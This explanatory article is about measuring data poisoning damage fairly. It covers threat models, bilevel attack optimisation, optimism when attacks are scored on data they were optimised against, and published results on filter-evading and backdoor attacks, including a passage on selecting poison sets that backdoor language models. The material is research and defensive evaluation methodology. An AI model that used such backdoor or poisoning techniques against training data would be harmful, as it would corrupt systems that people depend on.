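# Evaluating data poisoning attacks on held-out data the attacker has not seen

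## What is data poisoning, and how is its damage measured?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model works worse or does something the attacker wants. Researchers use "victim" for both the party that trains on the poisoned data and the model itself. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and models of healthcare and financial data.

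To measure the harm, an evaluator trains one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then compares their errors on a set of examples. The choice of set matters because many attackers build their poison by searching for whatever raises the model's error on their own examples. If the evaluator measures harm on those same examples, the figure mixes harm that would carry over to new data with the poison's fit to that sample.

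### Training, validation and test data

Supervised learning starts from labelled examples, such as emails marked spam or legitimate. Developers usually divide them into three parts. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the outputs fit the labels. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings that training doesn't determine, such as how long to train. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs. This estimate is reliable only if nobody has used the test set to make choices. If a developer tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score partly reflects the model's quality and partly a chance match with those examples.

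Attackers can poison a spam filter that learns from its users. When people mark emails as "spam" or "not spam", the service adds those labels to the training data and retrains the filter. An attacker with enough accounts can add false labels the same way. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, described spam groups reporting masses of spam as legitimate, with at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

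Poisoning can also make a spam filter reject legitimate mail. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers did this to SpamBayes, a filter that scores a message by its words. The attacker puts ordinary words into messages that end up in the training data as spam. After retraining, the filter gives legitimate mail containing those words a higher spam score and starts to discard it.

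### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers and sorted poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack, which Goldblum and colleagues call untargeted, raises the model's average error on ordinary inputs. The SpamBayes attack, for example, makes a spam filter mark so much legitimate mail as spam that the filter becomes useless, which is why NIST classifies such attacks as availability attacks.

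A targeted attack changes the output on one or a few inputs the attacker has picked, such as a single fraudulent invoice, and otherwise leaves the filter working as before. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a chosen trigger. For example, the attacker might teach the filter that every message with a certain odd phrase is legitimate. The attacker needs access to the training data to link the phrase to that label, and later needs access to the message to insert the phrase.

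Some attacks fall between these types. The Gmail campaigns shifted the filter's boundary in the spammers' favour, which affected more than a few chosen messages but did not cause a general breakdown. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack meant to make a classifier of handwritten digits read 8s as 3s. Adding up to 40 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50% and had little effect on most other digits. The paper calls this an availability attack aimed at a specific set of samples.

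### Budget, accuracy drop and success rate

The poisoning budget is the number of poisoned examples, often expressed as a fraction, epsilon, of the clean training set. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) define it that way in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, so an epsilon of 3% on 42,000 clean images allows 1,260 poisoned ones. Other researchers divide by the total number of clean and poisoned examples. Muñoz-González and colleagues, for example, count 60 points added to 1,000 as less than 6%. The two conventions nearly agree at small budgets, but an epsilon of 100% under the first is only 50% under the second. Attacks with the same epsilon are also not necessarily equally difficult. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks weakened as the training set grew, with epsilon held at 3%.

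For an indiscriminate attack the usual measure is the accuracy drop, and this is what "damage" means from here on. Lu and colleagues compute it in a fixed order:

1. Train the model on the clean training data and record its accuracy on the test set, acc1.
2. Generate the poison and add it to the clean training data.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the mixture, with the same procedure, and record its accuracy on the same test set, acc2.
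4. Report acc1 minus acc2.

The accuracy of one of their neural networks fell from 98.04% to 96.54%, a damage of 1.50 percentage points. Steps 1 and 3 use the same procedure because a shorter second training run could leave the model underfitted, and the evaluator would count the lost accuracy as damage. The difference can also be negative. In the same experiments, an earlier attack left one network slightly more accurate than before.

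Accuracy drop is a poor measure of a targeted attack, because one misfiled invoice among thousands of emails hardly changes the average. Evaluators therefore report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, they compute it over inputs carrying the trigger and also report accuracy on clean inputs, because a general drop in accuracy would reveal the attack. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that existing metrics are often insufficient for subtle effects, and they call for standardised benchmarks. What even a well-chosen metric shows depends on the examples used to compute it.

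### The attacker's two-level problem

The simplest poison is a batch of randomly mislabelled examples. Stronger attacks choose the poison by optimisation, and Lu and colleagues write the indiscriminate version as two nested problems:

```
choose D_p to maximise   L(D_v, w*)
where w* minimises       L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)   over all w
```

D_p is the set of poisoned examples. It is the only thing here that the attacker controls, and the budget caps its size. D_tr is the victim's clean training data, and ∪ combines the two sets. w is any setting of the model's parameters, and w* is the setting that training produces. L is the loss, which grows as the model's outputs move away from the correct labels. D_v is the attacker's validation set, the clean examples on which the attacker scores the result.

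The lower line describes ordinary training, in which the victim looks for the parameters with the least loss on the pool, unaware that part of it is poison. The upper line describes the attacker's search for the poison that gives the trained model the greatest loss on D_v. Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation because each candidate poison requires its own training run, which is why so much of the literature concerns shortcuts.

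D_p does not appear in the expression L(D_v, w*). The poison affects the score only through the parameters it produces, so the attacker needs to know how a small change in the poison would change the score, and the chain rule of calculus splits that into two factors:

```
change in L(D_v, w*) per change in D_p
   = (change in L(D_v, w*) per change in w*) × (change in w* per change in D_p)
```

The first factor comes from the examples in D_v, so an attacker who follows this method uses D_v at every step. The second factor describes how the poison affects training, and it accounts for most of the technical difficulty.

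Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, give an early, clear example of data poisoning. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. They trained one on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, and drew another 500 images as a validation set. The attack began with a copy of one image under the wrong label. In each round, they retrained the classifier with that image included, used the validation images to work out which pixel changes would raise the loss, and changed the poisoned image slightly in that direction. They stopped when the validation loss no longer rose by more than a set threshold. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

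Targeted and backdoor attacks use the same bilevel formulation with a different upper-level objective. In Cinà and colleagues' version, the attacker keeps the loss low on clean validation examples, so that the model still appears to work normally, and also lowers it on target examples labeled the way the attacker wants. In a backdoor attack, those target examples contain the trigger.

The formula does not specify where D_v comes from. It could be a sample the attacker collected, a slice of the victim's own data, or the test set on which the evaluator will later report the damage. The resulting accuracy drop means something different in each case.

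### Five roles, and how one file fills two

A poisoning experiment uses data for up to five purposes. The victim fits the model to training data. An attacker who cannot get that data uses surrogate data instead, ideally from the same distribution. The attacker uses a validation set to score and adjust the poison. The victim uses a model-selection set to compare settings or decide when to stop training. Researchers use the final test set only to report the damage, after the attacker and victim have made all their choices.

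Careful experiments use separate data to train the model, score the poison and test the attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues split the attacker's surrogate data into two non-overlapping parts, one for training a stand-in model and the other for scoring the poison. In their spam experiment, where the attacker knew the real training data, they used 100 of the 4,601 emails for training and 400 for validation, and tested on the rest. They warn that the validation error is a biased estimate of the true error, because the attacker optimises on it.

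The same data can easily end up serving as both D_v and the test set, partly because of how datasets are packaged. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, comes as 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with no third file. An experimenter who needs a D_v must take it from the training file or use the test file. Lu and colleagues split the training file into 42,000 images for training and 18,000 for D_v, and kept the 10,000 test images separate. Their appendix also mentions the alternative of using the test set as D_v, which can be a change to one variable in the code. The attack runs as before and the results table has the same format, but the test file is now used both to steer the poison and to measure the damage. The measured damage can then rise through optimism, which is the amount by which a score on the data used for optimisation exceeds the expected score on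 fresh data.

A second overlap is easy to miss because "validation set" has two meanings. In ordinary machine learning the set belongs to the developer, while in the attack literature it usually belongs to the attacker. Cinà and colleagues use the letter V for both the clean examples on which the attacker maximises the loss and the separate clean set that a defender may hold. If an experimenter uses the same file for both, the attacker raises the loss on exactly the examples the victim uses to choose a model, and the victim's choice lowers it again. A score on that file then reflects two rounds of selection in opposite directions. The set-up also assumes that the attacker can see the victim's private selection data, which is a strong assumption and should be stated. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), a paper on poisoning linear classifiers, merges a different pair of roles by having its attacker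 collect a training set and a "validation/surrogate" set.

### What the attacker knows

Which files the attacker may use depends on what the attacker is assumed to know, and the terms for these assumptions conflict. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge for indiscriminate attacks. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. A training-only attacker has all of these except the test data. A training-data-only attacker has only the training data.

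Muñoz-González and colleagues also use the term "perfect knowledge", but their list covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the trained parameters, and does not include test data. Lu and colleagues therefore cite their paper as an example of a training-only attack, so the same experiment is called "perfect knowledge" in one paper and "training-only" in another. NIST's closest term, "white-box", covers the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), and does not include test data either. Cinà and colleagues list test data as a separate item of knowledge and say that earlier work had not made it explicit, although some attacks depend on it.

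| Term | Used by | Victim's training data | Model and training procedure | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Lu and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Training-only | Lu and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Training-data-only | Lu and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Perfect knowledge | Muñoz-González and colleagues | yes | yes | not listed |
| White-box | NIST | yes | yes | not listed |
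| Limited knowledge with surrogate data | Muñoz-González and colleagues | replaced by similar data | algorithm only | not listed |

"Training-only" also has two meanings. Goldblum and colleagues use it for any attack that, unlike a backdoor, leaves test-time inputs unchanged, whether or not the attacker has seen the test set.

Lu and colleagues' training-only attacker still needs a validation set, D_v. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker can draw new examples from the underlying distribution. They concede that knowing the victim's training data is generally unrealistic, and suggest using a surrogate set from the same distribution in real settings. Lu and colleagues instead take D_v from the clean training file. Both approaches give the attacker clean, correctly labelled examples that closely resemble the test data, an advantage that is not obvious from the name "training-only".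 The training-data-only attacker lacks the training procedure, so it cannot solve the lower line of the two-level problem and changes labels instead. Random label flips do not use a validation set, so the choice of scoring set cannot inflate their measured damage as it can for an optimised attack.

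## Why does an attack look stronger on the data it was optimised against?

Biggio and colleagues noticed the effect in their 2012 experiment on support vector machines. For each pair of digits, they used 500 validation images to guide the attack and kept the MNIST test images, about 2,000 per digit, for the final measurement. They plotted the error on both sets as the attack progressed for three pairs (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0). Both errors rose, but the validation error generally overestimated the classification error, which they attributed to the smaller validation sample.

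An attack looks stronger on the validation images it was optimised against because, at every step, it changes the poison in whatever direction raises the error on those images. Part of the rise comes from a worse classifier, and part from a decision boundary that happens to misclassify more images in this sample than it would in others. Sample size alone would not produce this bias. If a classifier has a true error of 15%, its measured error on 500 random images will vary around 15% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 on 4,000 images. The smaller sample is noisier, but its measured error is too low about as often as too high. Sample size matters here because a small sample contains more noise for the attack to exploit.

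### A bracket around the strongest attack

Suppose the attacker can search every poison that the budget allows. Write L(p) for the expected loss, on new examples from the same source, of the model that results from poison p. Write L_S(p) for that model's average loss on the attacker's validation set, S. Let p̂ be the poison with the highest L_S, which the attacker finds, and p* the poison with the highest L, which is the strongest attack in reality. Hold the clean training data fixed, and let E[·] mean the average over all the validation sets the attacker might have drawn. Then:

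```
L_S(p̂)     ≥  L_S(p*)     because p̂ maximises L_S
E[L_S(p*)]  =  L(p*)       because p* does not depend on S
L(p*)       ≥  L(p̂)       because p* maximises L

so   E[L_S(p̂)]  ≥  L(p*)  ≥  E[L(p̂)]
```

On average, then, the strength of the strongest possible attack lies between the attacker's own score and the same poison's lower held-out score. The gap between the two scores is the optimism. The reported damage includes all of it, because the clean model's error on S is not biased in this way, provided nobody used S to train or choose that model.

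The inequalities concern averages, so an attack can still look stronger on held-out data in a single experiment. They also hold only for the quantity that the attacker maximises. Biggio and colleagues maximised the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers that lie too close to the boundary, and then reported the error rate. The two measures moved closely together on their artificial data, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they will.

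A bigger difficulty is that hardly any attack finds the exact maximum. Even choosing the best labels to flip is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note, so attackers use heuristics. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) states that its gradient-based solutions may be suboptimal. If the search stops at a weaker poison, that poison may score lower on S than p* would have, so the attacker's own score is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case. A held-out score is still a lower bound, apart from sampling noise, because no poison can do more expected damage than the strongest one.

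If the search stops within η of the highest possible L_S, the attacker's score plus η is again a ceiling, but gradient ascent does not provide a value for η. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) addresses this problem with an exact optimisation method. One objective it considers is the number of errors on a given test set. A proven maximum for that set would meet the condition that gradient attacks do not meet.

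Weak optimisation can understate an attack's strength by far more than testing on the data it was optimised against could plausibly overstate it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Both could alter 2.5% of the 40,000 training images. Gradient Cancelling, an earlier attack by Lu and colleagues and the strongest until then, lowered test accuracy by less than one point. The new method, which computes how each poisoned pixel affects the outcome of the whole training run, lowered it from 92.4% to 78%. Treating the older attack's score as the most damage possible would have underestimated the damage by about 13 points, unless overstatement from testing on the optimised data had happened to make up the difference.

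A weaker version of the bracket holds without a perfect optimiser. If the attacker lists K poisons before looking at S, scores them all on S and keeps the best, the search over that list is exact, so the same inequalities apply to the strongest attack on the list.

### A thousand candidate poisons

Suppose 1,000 candidate poisons each produce a model with a true error of 10%, and their sampling errors are independent. On 500 examples, each measured error has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.34 points. The largest of 1,000 independent normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured error averages about 10% + 3.24 × 1.34%, or 14.3%. (An exact binomial calculation gives slightly more.) On 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.30 points and the highest measured error averages about 11.0%.

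On fresh data, the winner's error returns to 10%. If the clean model's error were 5%, the attacker would report about 9.3 points of damage on the small set, but the damage on fresh data would be only 5 points.

In this example the held-out score is exactly right, because all the candidates are equally good. If one of the thousand instead has a true error of 12%, an attacker validating on 500 examples selects it only about 6% of the time, because at least one of the other 999 usually scores higher by chance. The attacker's own score averages about 14.4%, but the held-out error averages 10.1%, which is below the 12% that the best candidate would achieve. With 10,000 examples, the attacker nearly always selects the best candidate, and both averages are about 12%. So a small validation set inflates the attacker's score and also leads the attacker to choose a weaker poison.

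Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that does not rely on the normal approximation or on independence between candidates. For one classifier chosen without looking at S, the probability that the measured error on m examples misses the true error by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²m). For K such classifiers, the probability that at least one misses is at most K times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for τ gives:

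```
τ = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) )
```

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K scores lie within τ of the truth. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| | 500 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one score | 1.34 points | 0.30 points |
| Average score of the best of 1,000 | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| Average error of that winner on fresh data | 10% | 10% |
| Guaranteed margin τ, K = 1 | 6.1 points | 1.4 points |
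| Guaranteed margin τ, K = 1,000 | 10.3 points | 2.3 points |

An evaluator who tests one finished poison on an untouched test set has K = 1. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates: a million would raise it from 10.3 to 13.2 points on 500 examples. But the formula is useless for an attack that designs its own images. The poisoned image in the 2012 experiment had 28 × 28 pixels. Even with only 256 grey levels per pixel, there are 256^784 possible images, and the margin on 500 examples exceeds 200 percentage points.

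### Correlated models and gradient access

Poisoned models tend to fail on the same images because they share most of their training data and the whole training procedure. An unusually hard sample therefore raises all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. If every pair of the thousand scores has a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the variance comes from differences between candidates. The best candidate's score on 500 examples then appears to be 11.4% instead of 14.3%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that this similarity between models explains why ordinary image benchmarks have suffered so little from reuse.

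Access to gradients can have the opposite effect. An attacker who only sees scores gets one number per candidate poison and has to find a good one by chance. With gradients, the attacker learns how to change the poison to raise the loss on each validation image. In the support vector machine attack, the images that contribute to the gradient are the ones the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly gets right, which are the easiest to make it misclassify.

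The gradient on S is the population gradient plus an error specific to S, so following it raises the population loss and also fits the sample. The population gradient may be the larger part early in the search. Near the attack that is strongest on the population, however, it is close to zero, so almost all of the attacker's further gain on S is optimism, meaning gain that does not carry over to the population.

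*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* gives a harmless example of this, using the same family of methods to choose training data for a language model. It adjusted 270,679 example counts to lower the loss on 57 target questions for one benchmark and 23 for another. The loss on separate validation questions also improved, but the gap between the two sets widened with more steps as the selection overfitted to the target questions. The paper's poisoning experiment adjusts fewer values per target example, with about three million colour values (1,000 images of 3,072 values each) and 10,000 validation images. The attacker also had no access to the 10,000 test images behind the 78% figure, so fitting the validation images does not inflate it.

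### Using the same test set again and again

Researchers often tune an attack by running it, looking at the damage, changing the step size or the starting images, and running it again. This uses no gradient on the test data, but each choice depends on earlier results, so nobody can list the K candidates in advance and the simple bound no longer applies. Statisticians call this process adaptive data analysis.

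*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses pure noise to show that choosing a classifier's attributes with the help of a holdout set can inflate its accuracy on that set. The simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold. The analyst then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations. The predictions were correct for more than 63% of the holdout examples.

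A rough calculation accounts for the extra 13 points. By chance alone, an attribute's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The threshold keeps attributes whose correlation is above that level, and their average correlation is about 0.015. Five hundred votes that each lean 0.015 the right way add up to about 7.6, against a random spread of √500, or about 22. That lean is a third of a standard deviation, so the vote is right about 63% of the time. The small chance fits add up even though no single attribute fits the holdout well. By contrast, the optimism was only one point with a thousand independent candidates and a set of 10,000 examples.

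Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and bootstrapping would not have helped, since the analyst would still choose the attributes and test the final classifier on the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had already presented an efficient method for answering arbitrary adaptive questions, which needs a sample that grows with the square root of the number of questions. No other computationally efficient method can do much better. If the questions are fixed in advance, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of their number.

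Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which the analyst can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If the training and holdout averages roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the number of disagreements stays below roughly the square of that size. This would offer little protection against a poisoner, because optimising against the holdout tends to produce disagreements and would use up the budget. An attacker who already has the holdout file could also bypass Thresholdout and use the data directly.

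*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab et al., 2026) gives a current example of adaptive search. In its experiments on backdoor attacks against language models, the trigger, the model and the number of poisoned examples were held fixed, but success still ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples the attacker poisoned. Choosing 9 examples from a pool of 900 gives about 10^21 possible sets. The paper's method fine-tunes and tests the model on a small number of sets, then uses the results to train a predictor that takes little compute to run and can rank many more. The method then tests the most promising sets, repeats the cycle, and keeps the set with the highest measured success. The whole search fine-tunes and tests the model a few hundred times.

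They warn that when more candidate sets compete for the same number of tests, sets that the predictor overrates can displace stronger ones. This is again selection on noise, here from the predictor's errors. Testing the shortlisted sets corrects for those errors, but the measured success rates are also noisy because each is an average over a finite number of inputs. In their formal definition, every test uses the same evaluation inputs, held out from fine-tuning. The winning set's score on those inputs would therefore tend to overstate its success rate, and scoring it on new inputs would remove that bias.

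The optimism would be small compared with the effect the paper found. If there were 200 evaluation inputs, for example, noise would spread 300 equally strong sets over about 20 points, far less than the observed 77. So the paper is still right that an evaluator who tries only random poison sets can badly underestimate the worst case. Evaluators should search for the strongest set, as long as the final score comes from new inputs.

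### Does the record of ordinary benchmarks settle the matter?

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, apparently with little harm. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) defines test-set overfitting as the gap between accuracy on the test set and accuracy on the underlying distribution. It uses a newly built test set and concludes that tuning models by their test error had not caused overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extends the experiment to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

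Accuracy fell on the new images, but each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new set. If adaptation to the old set had caused the fall, the newest models should instead have fallen furthest, since their developers had the most opportunity to adapt. The 2019 paper attributes the fall to slightly harder images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that Yadav and Bottou also found no overfitting on a new MNIST test set.

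This is good evidence about developers who see one total score per model, and it applies reasonably well to a researcher who tunes an attack's settings by hand and occasionally checks the damage on the test set. The similarity argument also applies, since poisoned models resemble one another too. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* mentions another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, that reuse does less harm if analysts only check whether they have beaten the previous best. That explanation does not cover an attacker who reads the loss on every test example at every step.

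More importantly, a benchmark developer fits models to training data and uses the test set to choose among the finished models, while an attacker who maximises the loss on the test examples optimises the attack directly against them. This is closest to training on the test set, so these replications don't show that the attacker's score would be as high on new data. An attacker with such access may still be worth studying.

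### Poisoning results with both scores

The clearest published comparison is in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023), which uses poisoning to test six methods for solving two-level optimisation problems. The attacker could add noise of limited size to 9,000 of 45,000 MNIST training images to maximise a linear classifier's loss on 15,000 validation images. For each method, Grazzi et al. tried 200 random configurations, kept the one with the lowest validation accuracy, and reported its accuracy on the validation and test sets. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

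| Method | Accuracy on the attacker's validation images | Accuracy on test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | 73.57% | 76.78% | 3.21 points |
| BSGM | 75.05% | 78.05% | 3.00 points |
| Amigo | 75.09% | 78.01% | 2.92 points |
| ALSET†-DET | 80.30% | 83.03% | 2.73 points |
| ALSET† | 89.99% | 90.75% | 0.76 points |
| ALSET | 90.49% | 90.89% | 0.40 points |

Every attack looks stronger on the attacker's own images than on held-out images, and the gap is much larger for strong attacks than for weak ones. Sampling noise in this gap has a standard deviation of only about 0.55 points. Picking the best of 200 configurations would add about one point if their scores were independent, and less if they were correlated. The rest could well come from the gradient search, which adjusts about seven million pixel values to fit 15,000 images.

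Another possible explanation is that the validation images are harder for a linear classifier than the MNIST test images. The weakest attack already shows a difference of 0.4 points, and a difference in difficulty could grow as the classifier gets worse. Under that attack, the validation error is about 4% higher than the test error in relative terms. If the same ratio held for the strongest attack, difficulty would account for about one of its 3.2 points, leaving an optimism of roughly two points, though this is a guess. Most of the damage is still real, because test accuracy is 14 points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest.

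Grazzi and colleagues were comparing optimisers and do not discuss the gap. Their results tables also omit a clean model's accuracy on the two sets, which would help to separate optimism from a difference in difficulty between the sets. The literature, including the papers from 2025 and 2026, still seems to lack a direct measurement of optimism in poisoning. An evaluator could make one without much effort by scoring both the clean and the poisoned model on both sets, then subtracting the held-out damage from the damage on the attacker's validation set. They would repeat this over random splits of the same pool so that neither set is systematically harder.

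## When should the attacker be given the test set?

Some researchers deliberately give the attacker the test set, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version 2021). The paper concerns defenders who filter anomalous-looking examples out of their training data. Common filters had stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, and they wanted to know whether attacks built to evade the filters would do better.

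### The threat model and the results

Their threat model, the assumptions about what each side knows and can do, favours the attacker. The attacker sees the clean training data, the test set and the defender's whole procedure, including the filter, and then adds poison up to the budget. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which examples are poisoned and never sees the test set. The defender discards whatever the filter flags and trains on the rest.

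The main experiments used a linear support vector machine and five kinds of filter, including ones that remove examples far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, or badly fitted by a preliminary model. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

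These results apply to linear classifiers and the filters of the time. Lu and colleagues later ran one of the attacks, with the same 3% budget and no filter, on a three-layer neural network that reads handwritten digits. The network's accuracy fell by only 0.22 percentage points.

### How each attack uses the test examples

All three of Koh and colleagues' attacks use the test examples. The influence attack uses gradient ascent on the test loss, so the test set takes the place of the attacker's validation set and guides every step. The KKT attack first uses the test examples to find "decoy parameters", which are model settings that give high test error but low training error. It then looks for poison that would lead the victim's training to those settings. The min-max attack adapts an older method that maximises the loss on the training pool and needs no test data. Koh and colleagues added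 decoy parameters to help it evade loss-based filters, so their version uses the test examples too.

They also repeated the Enron attacks with an attacker who did not know the test emails and used the training data instead. Both columns below give the error on the test emails, which is about 3% without poison.

| Attack | Attacker knows the test emails | Attacker uses training data instead | Difference |
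|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 7.4 points |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 6.1 points |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 4.7 points |

Hiding the test emails weakened every attack, but the filters still failed. The min-max attack raised the error to 19% without seeing the test emails. Sampling noise aside, the headline figure of 24% therefore overstates by at most five points what an attacker without the test set could do. The influence attack lost the most, perhaps because it uses the test emails at every step, while the other two use them only to choose a target.

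The attacker's access to the test set explains only part of these differences. The attacker without access used the victim's training data instead, and training lowers the loss on exactly those examples, so they are a poor guide to errors on new email. Koh and colleagues expect that an attacker with a separate validation set would get results between the two columns, but they did not run that experiment.

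### Does a defence that assumes secrecy deserve trust?

Koh and colleagues concede that a real attacker might not have all this information. They grant it anyway, first because a defence should hold even against an attacker who has it, a principle known as security by design. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) traces the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In one of the paper's settings, the attacker has the victim's full fine-tuning dataset, the examples used to adapt a ready-made model to a task. This is plausible because such datasets are often public, or the attacker can collect much the same data from public sources.

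That reasoning works well for the filter and the training data, which exist before the attack and can leak, but less well for test data. In most experiments the test set represents inputs that a deployed model will receive later, such as emails that haven't been written yet, and these can't leak. Anyone can download the MNIST test images, but this doesn't justify giving them to the attacker, since no one deploys a classifier to read those particular 10,000 images.

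Researchers can accept the argument against secrecy and still withhold the test set. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) assumes a strong white-box attacker because it is evaluating defences. It lists the training data, features, learning algorithm and model parameters as things such an attacker may know, but does not list the test data. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) describes perfect-knowledge attacks as a way to estimate the worst case, but also keeps the attacker's validation examples separate from the test examples.

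Lu and colleagues argue that an attack that needs the test data is not always feasible, because test data are often proprietary. This is true of a company's private test file, although such files can leak. But an attacker who obtained the file would have little reason to maximise the errors on it, because the company would notice the damage the next time it ran its tests. A sensible attacker would keep the error on that file low and cause errors on other inputs. The stronger objection to giving the attacker the test set is that nobody knows which inputs the model will receive in the future.

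### When the attacker chooses the examples

The second reason to give the attacker the test set is that an attacker with a particular aim chooses which examples matter, and therefore knows them. Koh and colleagues imagine someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every website from a certain domain as real news. The defender may not know this aim, and in that case cannot test for it.

This is a good reason to let the attacker choose the kind of example that counts, but it does not always justify showing the attacker the examples themselves. The owner of the domain can read every article already on it, but the classifier will also run on articles that appear next month. An evaluator who wants to know whether the attack will work on new articles should let the attacker optimise on some of the domain's existing articles, then measure success on others.

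The argument also gives little support to the Enron and IMDB results. Those attacks were indiscriminate, meaning the attacker aimed to raise the average error over the distribution from which both the clean training data and the test examples were drawn. Such an attacker benefits from knowing the distribution, for example by collecting a lot of similar email. Knowing which emails are in the test set only adds the ability to fit that sample, which doesn't increase the error on other email.

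The evaluator should give the attacker the test set when it contains every input the attack is meant to affect and a real attacker would have it too. Suppose an agency plans to sort a fixed archive of 10,000 documents once, and the attacker has a copy. The harm is the number of documents misfiled. Because the attack doesn't need to work on any other documents, testing it on the archive doesn't overstate its success. The same applies to an attacker who wants one particular file misclassified and already has it, although attacks on single inputs raise other testing problems.

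### Matching the attacker to the claim

Whether to share the test set depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Attacker has the test set | Attacker does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| The defence withstands a strong attacker | Good evidence, if the search was thorough and the damage stayed small | Weaker evidence, since a better-informed attacker might do more |
| A realistic attacker would cause this much harm | Valid only if the inputs that matter are fixed and the attacker could know them | Valid if the attacker uses only data that a real one could collect |
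| Attack A is stronger than attack B | Valid only for attackers who have the test set, and only if both attacks use it | Valid for attackers without the test set, if both attacks get the same data |

Comparisons between attacks go wrong most easily when only one attack had the test set. On Enron, the KKT attack beat the influence attack by 22.6% to 18.3% with the test emails and by 16.5% to 10.9% without them. But comparing the influence attack's 18.3% with the test emails to the KKT attack's 16.5% without them would make the influence attack look stronger. Lu and colleagues complain that researchers test attacks under subtly different assumptions, which makes comparisons somewhat unfair. They hold the attacker's knowledge fixed in their own benchmark.

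Giving every attack the same test set doesn't fully solve this, because some attacks make more use of it than others. On Enron, the min-max attack led the influence attack by 5.4 points when both had the test emails and by 8.1 points when neither did. The ranking stayed the same, but it could have reversed if the two attacks had been closer.

The distortion is greatest when the baseline does not optimise at all. Müller and colleagues compared random label flips with a gradient-based attack on seven small datasets, using up to 10% poison. Average test accuracy fell from 96% to 90% with random flips and to 88% with the gradient attack, and on four of the datasets the two attacks gave the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. These scores come from held-out examples. The gradient attack's modest lead would probably have looked larger on the attacker's validation set, because optimising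 on that set inflates only its score.

### Why a pass tells more than a failure

Suppose an attacker who has the test set searches thoroughly and can raise the test error only from 3% to 5%. An attacker with less information could not have raised it above 5% either, because any poison they could find within the budget was also available to the first attacker. By the bracket derived earlier, the same limit holds on average for new examples.

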